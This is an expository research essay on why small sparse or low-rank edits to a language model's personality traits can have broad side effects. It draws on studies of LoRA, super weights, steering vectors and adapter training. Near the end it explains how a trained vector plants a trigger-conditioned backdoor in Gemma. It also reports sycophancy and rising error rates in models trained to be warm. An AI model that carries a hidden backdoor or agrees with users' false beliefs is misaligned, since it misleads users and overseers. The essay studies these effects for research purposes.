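# Why a sparse or low-rank edit to a language model's traits need not have a local effect on its behavior

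## What counts as a small update and what counts as a local effect

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Companies that build chat assistants on these models care about an assistant's character as well as its knowledge, including how warm or blunt it is and how readily it gives way. A developer could change one such trait by retraining the whole network, but retraining costs a lot and can disturb behavior the developer wanted to keep. Many developers therefore change only a small part of the network, or restrict the change to a mathematically simple form, and hope that a small change inside the model will have few side effects on its behavior. Whether that hope is justified depends on what counts as a "small" change and what counts as a "local" effect.

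A trait edit is a change meant to raise or lower one of a language model's values, preferences or personality traits. For example, if an assistant answers correctly but curtly, its developer might want to make it more considerate, more accommodating and slower to argue. The developer would want this increase in agreeableness without the assistant starting to endorse false claims or help with requests it used to refuse.

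### Weights, activations and directions

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, often billions of them, arranged in matrices. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each text using those weights. A changed weight stays changed in every later conversation, but an activation lasts for only one computation.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, for each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream by taking a linear projection of the vector as its input, and writes to the stream by adding its result back in. A layer consists of attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and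 a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

A feature direction is a direction in the space of activations along which the activations vary with a concept or a disposition. Agreeableness seems to have something like one. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, had 11 open models answer questions in an agreeable, an extraverted or a neurotic character, and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to tell the three apart. The lowest layers held little information about the character, while the upper layers separated the three almost perfectly. In the models they went on to edit, pushing the activations across a classifier's boundary changed the personality of the replies, even when the prompt asked for a different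 one. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), however, reports that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that a developer adds to the activations, so a direction can evidently track a trait well and still give poor control over it.

Unlike both of these methods, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer trains the model further on chosen examples, here perhaps a few thousand considerate replies. Full fine-tuning may change every weight.

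### Four measures of an update's size

The update is the difference between the new weights and the old ones. It can be small in at least four respects:

- the number of weights it changes. An update that leaves 99% of a model's weights exactly as they were has a parameter sparsity of 99%.
- its rank, which is the number of independent directions it can write to, and equally the number it can read from.
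- its norm, or overall magnitude. The usual version squares every entry of the update, adds up the squares and takes the square root.
- the number of layers it touches.

An update can be small on one of these measures and large on another. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most common low-rank method, the low-rank adapter. The method freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, so the new matrix is W₀ + BA. B has r columns and A has r rows, so the rank of the update cannot exceed r.

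A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-one update to it is the product of a column vector u and a row vector v, so it can be stored as 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as the matrix contains. But the update changes the entry in row i and column j by uᵢ × vⱼ, so if neither vector contains a zero, every entry in the matrix changes.

| Update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Numbers stored | Entries changed | Rank |
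|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every entry on the diagonal | 4,096 | 4,096 (0.02%) | 4,096 |
| Product of two vectors without zeros | 8,192 (0.05%) | 16,777,216 (100%) | 1 |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 262,144 (1.6%) | up to 100% | at most 32 |

An update that changes every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and nothing else is sparse but has full rank. Doubling an update doubles its norm without changing its rank or the number of weights it changes. An update of norm 1 could change a single entry by 1 or all 16.8 million entries by 1/4,096 each.

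Real edits are small in different ways. Hu and colleagues put adapters into every layer, but the resulting update takes little storage. On GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, rank-4 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix cut the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, apply rank-one updates to a target MLP layer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, train a few percent of the attention heads and freeze everything else, without an adapter to limit the rank of the change inside those heads.

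Hu and colleagues argue for LoRA on the basis of memory, storage and speed. The claim that a low-rank update also has a narrow effect on behavior is separate and needs its own evidence.

### Input locality and trait locality

The term "local" comes from research on model editing, most of which concerns facts. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. If an edit makes Boris Johnson the answer to who is prime minister of the UK, its scope includes rephrasings of that question and entailed questions, such as which country Johnson leads. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which uses rank-one updates, gives the question of which team Messi plays for as an example that should fall outside the scope. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) measures locality as the share of out-of-scope prompts on which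 the edited model's prediction matches the original model's.

Researchers can't test every out-of-scope prompt, as *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) points out, so they measure locality on a chosen sample, and the result depends on how hard the sample is. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ten neighboring scenarios for each edit of a moral judgment. After an edit that makes the model treat neglect of duty as a sign of autonomy rather than irresponsibility, the neighboring prompts show whether the model also uses "autonomy" in cases where "irresponsibility" is still the better word.

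All these tests compare behavior across prompts. They measure input locality, which an edit has when it changes behavior only on the intended kinds of prompt. That is most of what a developer wants when editing a fact, but it is close to the wrong standard for a trait. A developer who makes an assistant more considerate wants it to be more considerate whether the conversation is about taxes, grief or Python, without the rest of its character changing. An edit has trait locality when it changes only the intended trait, even on prompts where that trait shows.

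Locality across inputs is easy to confuse with locality across traits. *Editing Personality for Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark in which an edit makes a model agreeable, extraverted or neurotic about a single topic, such as the band Coldplay. Its "drawdown" score measures disturbance on other topics, so a model that became both agreeable and dishonest about Coldplay could still do well on it. An edit that fails can also have low drawdown. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the editing method from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* had a drawdown of 0.79, against 23.83 for a plain instruction in the prompt, but only 29.8% of its replies displayed the target trait, about the rate expected from guessing among three traits.

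Measuring trait locality requires scoring traits that the edit was not meant to change. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered one of 24 traits at a time, by prompting or by training rank-32 adapters, and scored the result on all 24. Over 237 successful runs, the median ratio of off-target change, or spillover, to on-target change was 0.27. Trait locality is therefore a matter of degree, and a typical edit is fairly but not fully local. Part of the spillover may come from the data rather than the model, because example replies written to show one trait carry cues about others. Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and training on neutral examples, which targeted no particular trait, still moved traits somewhat.

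The closest real case to the agreeable assistant comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the model's side of 3,667 message pairs in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five models on the result, four of them with LoRA. Across four sets of factual and medical questions, errors rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points in their regression (the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points). When the user's message also stated a false belief, the gap in errors between the warm and original models was 11 points. Yet scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, apart from one small model's drop on the knowledge test, and the models refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only those tests would have concluded that the edit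 had no side effects. Training two of the models on cold replies instead left errors between 3 points higher and 13 points lower, so the warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, looks responsible.

Where the intended trait ends is partly the developer's choice, and the developer has to make it before the edit. Otherwise, the developer could redescribe any side effect as part of the target. For example, a developer who makes a model more agreeable could count sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, as part of agreeableness. But models can apparently have one without the other. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play personas of varying agreeableness and found that more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of the models. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B.

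### The inference from small to local

Put as an argument, the hope behind small edits runs as follows:

1. The edit touches few parameters.
2. Each behavior depends on parameters of its own.
3. So behaviors that depend on untouched parameters stay as they were.
4. So the effect of the edit is local.

For a trait edit, "local" in the conclusion has to mean trait locality. Premise 1 also has to be revised before it applies to LoRA, because a merged rank-one update can change every entry of a matrix. A defender of the argument can reply that the edit changes few directions, but then premise 2 has to be that each behavior depends on its own directions.

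Chen and colleagues supply the best evidence for premise 2. They studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each attention head, they swapped in the activations from a prompt in which the user agrees, and measured how much this reduced the model's tendency to apologize. About 4% of the heads had a noteworthy effect, and disabling these heads step by step cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. Training only the selected heads then reduced sycophancy at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning, with little loss in reasoning, arithmetic or coding. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) likewise finds the relevant information in a small subset of heads in Google's Gemma-3. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), zeroing 32 selected heads out of 576 brought measured sycophancy to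 0.43, compared with 0.59 for a control in which 32 heads were picked at random.

These experiments show that sycophancy depends heavily on a few heads. Premise 2 also requires that little else depends on those heads, and tests of arithmetic and coding are a weak check on that. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues passed similar tests. Hwang and colleagues, who describe their rank-one method as "surgical", lowered the expression of agreeableness in a small Qwen model from 0.83 to 0.65. They checked the replies for fluency, coherence and coding skill, but not for honesty or sycophancy.

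Premise 2 rests on three assumptions. The first is that behaviors do not share components, so that an attention head that contributes to sycophancy does not also contribute to ordinary politeness. The second is that feature directions do not overlap, so that moving activations along the agreeableness direction does not change their projection onto the honesty direction. This is doubtful because the residual stream has limited space. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The third is that models learn traits separately. The best-known reason to question this is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, produces broad harmful behavior.

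A low-rank update can still produce a large change in behavior. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task, in matrices whose full rank is 12,288. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked two of their models for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Errors rose there too, though the increase was smaller and less consistent. A prompt changes no weights, so its update is zero on all four measures. At least some of the link between warmth and error was therefore already present in the unedited models, and making the update smaller does not remove it.

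## What a small update guarantees mathematically

How much a weight update changes a model's behavior on a prompt depends on both the update and the activations that the changed weights receive. Sparsity and rank describe only the update, so they don't determine how much the behavior changes.

### Rank-one and single-weight updates

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. If a developer adds a rank-one update b aᵀ (column vector b times row vector aᵀ), the output becomes

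(W + b aᵀ)x = Wx + b(a·x)

The dot product a·x is a single number, found by multiplying each entry of a by the matching entry of x and adding the results. So the update can only add b, scaled by a·x, to the output. If a·x is zero, the output doesn't change.

Two such edits to the same layer can be the same size but affect different sets of prompts. Call each entry of x a channel, and suppose that channel 1 equals 5 on every prompt, while channel 2 equals 5 on medical prompts and 0 on all others. In the "always-on" edit, a has a 1 in channel 1 and zeros elsewhere. In the "medical" edit, a has a 1 in channel 2 and zeros elsewhere. Both edits use the same b, a vector of length 1, so they have the same rank and norm and change the same number of weights. But the always-on edit adds 5b to the layer's output on every prompt, while the medical edit does so only on medical prompts.

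The same holds for a single weight. If a developer changes the weight in row i and column j by δ, only output channel i changes, by δ × xⱼ. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this edit has a parameter sparsity of more than 99.99999%. Even so, changing a weight in column 1 would affect every prompt, while changing one in column 2 would affect only medical prompts.

A rank-one update has no effect on inputs with a·x = 0, which fill a 4,095-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. If a and x pointed in random directions, a·x would typically be about 1/64 of the product of their lengths, so the update would have little effect on most inputs. But training does not choose a at random. For one training example at one token position, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is the product of an error vector and the activation at that position. A step of gradient descent is therefore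 a rank-one update in which a points along the training activation. The step affects a new input in proportion to the dot product of the two activations, so it has a larger effect on other prompts when their activations have more in common with the training activation.

### The average effect over many inputs

For an update ΔW of any rank, the average squared size of the change in the output is

E‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

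Here E is the average over inputs, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ is the second-moment matrix of the activations, whose entry in row j and column k is the average of xⱼ × xₖ. The formula follows because the squared length of any vector v equals tr(v vᵀ). Setting v = ΔW x gives tr(ΔW x xᵀ ΔWᵀ), where only x xᵀ varies between inputs, so averaging replaces it with Σ.

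The formula reduces to ‖b‖² times the average of (a·x)² for a rank-one update, and to δ² times the average of xⱼ² for a single weight. If 10% of prompts are medical, the average squared effect is 25 for the always-on edit and 2.5 for the medical edit. On the other 90% of prompts, the averages are 25 and 0. The average also doesn't show how an effect is distributed, since an edit with a·x = 50 on 1% of prompts and 0 elsewhere also has an average squared effect of 25. A developer who cares about particular prompts should therefore compute Σ on those prompts separately.

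The formula contains neither the number of changed weights nor the rank of the update. For a given norm, the largest possible average squared effect is the squared norm times the largest eigenvalue of Σ. This eigenvalue is the mean squared activation along the direction where activations are strongest. A rank-one update reaches the maximum if it acts only on the activations' component in that direction. An update that spreads the same norm evenly over all directions has a smaller average effect, unless activations are equally strong in every direction.

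In real models, some channels of the residual stream carry much larger values than others. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which draws mainly on the Llama and Qwen models, describes "massive activations", outliers that appear in a small number of channels and often exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude. Transformers normalize the residual stream before a layer reads from it. At tokens with massive activations, normalization produces a sparse vector that is nearly constant from prompt to prompt. Editing a weight that reads from one of the affected channels therefore acts much like an always-on edit at those tokens, because it changes the layer's input by nearly the same amount from prompt to prompt.

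All this describes the immediate output of one matrix, which later layers may amplify or cancel. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for the whole model. Suppose a small training step Δ changes the model's output probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of at most K, where zero means no change. Then √(ΔᵀFΔ) is at most about √(2K), where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the output probabilities are to each weight and each pair of weights. This limits the size of the step, with sensitive weights counted more heavily, but not the number of weights that change. A step that changes only one sensitive weight can therefore reach the limit, even though many less sensitive weights could change with little effect on the outputs.

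### Training with most weights frozen

A developer can make an update sparse by freezing most of the weights during training. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the training loss with respect to weight i, and let η be the learning rate. The mask mᵢ is 1 if weight i may change and 0 if it is frozen, so one step of gradient descent changes weight i by −η mᵢ gᵢ.

Let s be a score for some other behavior on some other prompt, such as the log-probability that the assistant endorses a user's false belief, and let hᵢ be its derivative with respect to weight i. For a small enough step, s changes by approximately

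Δs ≈ −η Σ gᵢ hᵢ, summed only over the weights with mᵢ = 1

Freezing a weight removes its term from the sum, which limits the number of terms but not their total. Suppose a model has a million weights, and gᵢ hᵢ is +0.001 for half of them and −0.001 for the other half. The full sum is zero, so ordinary training would leave s unchanged. A mask that trains only 10,000 of the weights with positive terms has a parameter sparsity of 99%, but its sum is 10. Here the sparser update has a side effect because the mask removes the terms that would have cancelled it.

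A mask chosen at random does not help much either. If it allows only 1% of the weights to change, the expected change in s falls to 1% of what it was, but so does the expected progress on the intended trait. A developer who then raises the learning rate until the assistant is agreeable enough can expect roughly the original ratio of side effect to intended effect. To improve that ratio, the developer needs enough information about s to select weights that are useful for the intended trait and whose effects on s are small or cancel out. All of this holds only for small steps, because the derivatives change during training.

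### One weight with model-wide effects

Removing a single weight can destroy a language model's ability to generate text, which is the clearest evidence that changing few weights need not have a limited effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing one such "super weight" raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about a thousandfold and reduced accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, some of them larger, did little damage. According to Apple, where the researchers worked, Llama-7B has one super weight among its roughly 7 billion weights. In an example from Wesel's *Language models are getting harder to kill* (2025), the intact model completes "my favorite condiment is" with mustard, while the model without its super weight produces a string of stray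 symbols.

The single-weight formula accounts for much of this. Each output channel of an MLP is a sum of thousands of weight-activation products. Graphcore's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a summary of the work, explains that one product dominates the sum at the super weight's output. The weight need not be the largest in the matrix, because the activation it multiplies can be very large. The resulting output enters the residual stream and, as Apple describes, persists through the later layers with the same magnitude and position whatever the prompt. It normally suppresses common words such as "the", whose probability rises sharply when the super weight is removed. Restoring the large activation by hand recovers only part of the lost performance, so the weight must also matter through smaller contributions to other activations.

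*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) demonstrates more cleanly that position matters. The experiment swapped a random vector's largest value into different channels, then fed the vector into the MLP block that produces a model's massive activations. Massive activations appeared when the value was in channel 894, but not when it was in channel 0 or channel 1742. A swap only reorders the vector's entries, so its norm was the same each time.

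Later work has confirmed super weights in several models, though perhaps not in all. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set between one and six known super weights to zero in each of five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951 and cut accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions from 60.6% to 27.0%. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 10 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

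Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights from five other models and found no measurable effect. They picked those weights by size rather than by the activation spikes that mark super weights, so these models may have super weights elsewhere. Wesel looked for activation spikes in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Only one of the models tested, Qwen3-MoE, lost the ability to write coherent text. However, *SBFA* (2025) reports that changing a single stored bit can cut accuracy to near zero in models as recent as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

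A developer who wants a more agreeable assistant is unlikely to delete a super weight, and would notice at once if it happened. Subramanian and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary edit by training only 4,096 weights of OLMo-1B on the science questions. When they trained the top-ranked super-weight candidates, accuracy fell from 60.65% to 26.30%, about the rate of guessing. When they trained 4,096 random positions in the same kind of matrix, it rose to 64.18%. Two equally sparse updates therefore had opposite effects on accuracy. However, the random control used a single training run, and the experiment did not hold the norms of the two updates equal, so the size of the changes may explain some of the difference.

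### Dense updates with no effect on protected inputs

A dense update need not have a broad effect either. Suppose a developer edits a 2×2 weight matrix and wants to keep its output on the input (1, 1) unchanged. Adding 1 to both weights in the first column and subtracting 1 from both in the second changes every weight, but each output on (1, 1) changes by 1 − 1 = 0. Adding 1 to only the top-left weight changes the first output on that input by 1.

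The same cancellation works in large matrices. If a developer protects 1,000 activation vectors in a layer with 4,096 channels, at least 3,096 independent directions have a dot product of zero with all of them. An update that reads only from those directions can change all 16.8 million weights, have a rank of 3,096 and have any norm, yet add exactly zero to the layer's output for each protected vector. Methods that project updates away from protected inputs rely on this. The guarantee assumes that earlier layers stay the same, since otherwise the protected prompts produce different activations. It also doesn't cover a prompt whose activations only resemble the protected ones.

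### Sparse updates of full rank

Sparsity and low rank also don't always occur together in the training that developers ordinarily do. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies, and reinforcement learning trains it to favor replies that score well. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models before and after each kind of training. Its reinforcement learning category includes methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, such as direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers often use such methods to shape an assistant's manner, so the results are relevant to trait edits.

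Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, although nothing in the training was designed to produce sparsity. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In the four models whose ranks Mukherjee and colleagues report, the reinforcement learning updates averaged between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. A sparse update can have nearly full rank because even if only 5% of the entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix change, each row contains about 205 changed entries, and if these are scattered, the rows will almost certainly be linearly independent. The changes were also spread across the layers. Nearly every matrix received a similarly sparse update, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed.

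Mukherjee and colleagues then trained the model again from the same starting point, allowing only the weights that had changed in the first run to change. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights ended up the same as in the unrestricted run, and with a second algorithm, PRIME, 90.5% did. With a looser threshold for equality, all of them matched. The restricted run was a sparse edit, but it produced nearly the same model as the unrestricted run, so it should also have produced any side effects of the unrestricted training.

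The share of weights that count as unchanged also depends on the number format. These models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores small numbers more finely than large ones. Neighboring values are about 0.004 apart near 0.5, but about 0.00006 apart near 0.01. Adding 0.0005 to a weight of 0.01 therefore changes the stored value, while adding it to a weight of 0.5 doesn't, because the result rounds back to 0.5. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold is unreliable in this format, and counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. On a partly newer set of models, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

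Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which left fewer changes too small to store. They also cite another group's finding that it mostly vanishes in a 32-bit format, with no gain in performance. Rounding cannot be the whole explanation, since the training software keeps its running totals in 32 bits, and different runs from one starting model tend to change the same weights. In one layer of a small Qwen model, the sets of weights changed by two runs had an average overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training consistently tends to change certain weights and that rounding exaggerates this tendency. This complicates judging an edit by its sparsity, because the same training can look sparse or dense depending on the number format.

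### What a small update does limit

The best argument for small edits is that they are limited in the kinds of change they can make. Neural FOXP2 (Saha, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is a method for making Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama 3 8B. Its developers argue that a sparse, low-rank edit narrows the possible shifts in the model's outputs and makes the mechanism easier to audit.

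A model's last step multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix U, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If an edit adds a multiple of a fixed vector b to the stream just before this step, the logits shift by the same multiple of Ub. Even if the vocabulary contains over 100,000 tokens, the edit can shift their logits only in the fixed proportions given by Ub, and an auditor can list the tokens with the largest entries in Ub. An edit with r directions can produce r such patterns and their combinations. This guarantee is weaker for edits in earlier layers, because the later layers transform b differently on different prompts.

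Neural FOXP2 changes activations at run time, not weights, so it tests the idea only indirectly for weight edits. Saha and colleagues train an autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They select features that are more active on the Hindi version of a prompt than on the English one, and that make Hindi tokens more likely when increased. Within those features, they find the few directions that account for most of the difference between the languages. The edit shifts activations along these directions in a chosen band of layers and subtracts a component associated with English.

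The full method, which restricted the edit to selected features and to low rank, raised a score for defaulting to Hindi from 0.10 to 0.78, with a leakage into Spanish of 0.03. Either restriction alone did worse. The score was 0.60 and the leakage 0.09 with only the feature restriction, compared with 0.54 and 0.18 with only the low-rank restriction. But an equally sparse edit to random features raised the score by only 0.05, to 0.15, and leaked more than that, 0.08, so the benefit evidently came from which features were selected rather than how few.

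The evidence is also thin because the leakage score covers one other language in one model, and Saha and colleagues describe what several of their controls "should" show. Citing super weights, they warn that "small edits need not be safe edits" and advise developers to avoid or freeze outlier weights.

Some sparse edits have a strict limit on where they act. A model's embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up a token's row wherever that token appears in the text. Changing the row for a rare token, such as part of an obscure surname, directly affects only the positions where that token appears. Attention can carry the effect to later positions, but a text without the token gives exactly the same result as before. This assumes that the model has a separate matrix for scoring output tokens. Some models use the same matrix for both, in which case the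 change also affects that token's logit at every position. The edit is local because the token is rare. The row for "the" contains just as many weights, and changing it would affect almost every English text.

Limits on the kind of change and limits on where it occurs are thus separate, and an edit can have either without the other:

| Edit | Changes it can make | Where it can act directly |
|---|---|---|
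| Rank-one update b aᵀ | Multiples of b in the matrix's output | Wherever a·x is not zero |
| One weight in row i, column j | Output channel i only | Wherever input channel j is not zero |
| Embedding row of a rare token | Any change to that token's initial vector | Only where the token occurs |
| Dense update that cancels on protected activations | Almost any | Everywhere except on the protected activations and their combinations |

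Low rank limits only the kind of change. For a trait edit, which is supposed to act on nearly every prompt, this limit gives trait locality only if adding b changes agreeableness and nothing else. Whether it does depends on what the later layers do with b, which the rank of the update does not determine.

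## Low-rank writes onto directions that much of the model reads

An edit that adds a vector b to the residual stream changes the input of every later layer, so it can affect many separate computations. The size of each effect depends on the direction of b.

### How later layers read an added vector

Suppose an edit adds b to the stream at one token's position. In the next layer, each attention head multiplies the stream at every position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the stream. The vector b can enter this calculation in three places:

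- It changes the query by W_Q b, which affects where the edited position takes information from.
- It changes the key by W_K b, which affects how much later positions take from the edited one.
- It changes the value by W_V b, which affects what they take.

The MLP also reads b. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the stream with its weight vector w, so b changes the neuron's input by w·b. The heads and neurons then write their altered results to the stream, and the next layer reads those results along with b. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, a write at the end of layer 10 can reach 704 heads and 22 MLPs.

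Elhage and colleagues call such connections "virtual weights". If an earlier layer writes with one matrix and a later layer reads with a matrix W, the product of the two matrices gives the first layer's direct effect on the second. A rank-one update b aᵀ to the writing matrix adds (Wb)aᵀ to that product, so editing one matrix changes the virtual weights to every later layer where Wb is nonzero.

In practice, Wb may be small for most heads, because a head often works with only 64 or 128 of the stream's thousands of dimensions. If b points in a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream, on average only 1/32 of its squared length lies in the 128 dimensions that a head's query matrix reads. Elhage and colleagues note that heads can easily use separate parts of the stream without interacting. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads delete what earlier layers wrote.

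Far more circuits seem to read from some directions than from others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which studies models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds a direction for each vocabulary token by measuring how a change in the activations affects the chance that the model produces the token, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. These directions interact with the model's weights more broadly than other feature directions do, as one would expect if many circuits write to them and read from them. Most of the model's features lie outside this set, but some that matter for an assistant's character lie inside it. After a base model is trained to be an assistant, reactions such as empathy appear along these directions while the model is still processing the user's message. Many circuits could therefore read an edit that wrote along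 one of these directions.

### Adapters that act as steering vectors

Ordinary training can settle on a single write direction even when the adapter has room for many. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on the MLPs of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, either in every layer or in just one. They were studying out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model applies what its training examples jointly imply to prompts unlike any of them. Three of their tasks were:

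- Risky or safe behavior. The model learns to pick the risky option in every example (or the safe one), without labels saying which is which. The test asks it to describe its own attitude to risk.
- Locations. The model learns distances and compass directions between other cities and one that has a codename, such as "City 12345". The test asks which city it is and for facts about it.
- Functions. The model learns the outputs of a Python function that has a random name. The test asks it to describe the function in words or code.

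On the risk task, an adapter in a single layer did as well as adapters in all layers, provided that layer was roughly between 20 and 30. On the other two tasks, functions and locations, adapters in all layers failed the test almost completely. A single adapter in a suitable layer did well on functions and had some success on locations, probably because it overfitted less.

Wang and colleagues then examined what the single-layer adapters wrote. They recorded the vector that the adapter added to the layer's output at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage on naval history. They compared every pair of these 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and -1 for opposite ones. On the three tasks above, its absolute value was almost always close to 1. The adapter could write to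 64 directions, but it wrote along essentially one, even on the unrelated passage.

Cosine similarities ignore length, and their absolute values also ignore sign, so the adapter could have added more of the vector on some tokens than on others, or added its opposite. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted a fixed vector from the adapter and used that instead. On the functions task, this also produced out-of-context generalization in early layers, though less reliably and less strongly.

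Wang and colleagues also froze the whole model and trained a single vector from scratch. On all three tasks, it generalized as well as the adapters or better. But they added the vector only at the last token before the answer in the risk task, and only at the codename in the other two.

Their hypothesis, which they call "fuzzy", is that the original model already represents the relevant concept and that circuits for many tasks already use this representation. Training finds a vector that moves the activations toward that representation, which affects all of those circuits. This would explain how training a model to choose between two options could change the way it describes itself.

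Some of the evidence fits this well. The vector from the adapter trained on safe choices was most similar to the output directions for words such as "cautious" and "lowering", and for words meaning "reduce" in several other languages. In an earlier account of the same project, *Interim research report: Mechanisms of awareness*, Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2025) used 288 questions, such as whether to post a meme that will certainly get 100 likes or one that could get either 1,000 or none. When they added the vector at each layer in turn, it affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers, so the two probably share much of the same mechanism.

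Other evidence makes it less likely that a single existing direction explains these results. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training on the functions task with different random seeds, the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with one another and with the obvious candidate for such a direction, the difference between the activations for the real function and those for its codename. In the risk task, Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the vector they trained directly and the one they extracted from an adapter. Many different vectors can apparently produce the same behavior, perhaps because later layers convert them into the same representation.

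Of the three tasks, the risk task is the most relevant to trait edits, because attitude to risk resembles a personality trait. But the tests covered only risk, so they don't show whether the same vector also changed the model's honesty or agreeableness.

### How a constant vector can have a conditional effect

Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to choose the risky option when the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. This kind of hidden conditional behavior is called a backdoor. They again trained a single vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was there. Accuracy was close to 100% on new prompts of the same kind. It isn't obvious how this could work, since the vector contains no information about the prompt.

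Attention may explain why adding b changes the model's behavior only when the trigger is present. Suppose a head at the last token gives each of 100 tokens a score of 0, and so a weight of 1%. Adding b changes the last token's query by W_Q b. If this raises the trigger token's score to 5 and leaves the others at 0, the weight on the trigger becomes e⁵ / (e⁵ + 99), or about 60%. The head now copies mostly from the trigger token, and if that token's value vector points toward risky choices, the model will tend to make one. Without the trigger, no key matches the change in the query, so the weights stay the same.

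Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by restoring the original model's queries at the last token while leaving the vector in place. When they did this in all layers, the backdoor stopped working, so it depends on the changed queries. The idea that the trigger's value points toward risk is still a conjecture.

An MLP can also make the effect of a constant vector depend on the prompt. Some neurons output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a neuron's input is −3 on most prompts and −0.5 on prompts in which a user states an opinion, a vector that adds 1 to the input will activate the neuron only on the prompts with an opinion.

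The backdoor didn't generalize out of context when Wang and colleagues asked the model whether it had one. Models in earlier work by another group could report their backdoors to some extent, but here the vector and the adapters both did worse than the original model. Since the adapters failed too, this doesn't show that a fixed vector is less capable than an adapter. Engels and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may have been luck, or that Gemma 3 12B may be too small.

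A constant write can therefore change behavior much more on some prompts than on others. A developer who adds an agreeableness vector and tests it only on everyday questions could find a mild effect and miss a much larger one on other prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar unevenness in their warm models, whose extra errors were more common when the user stated a false belief, though they didn't trace the cause.

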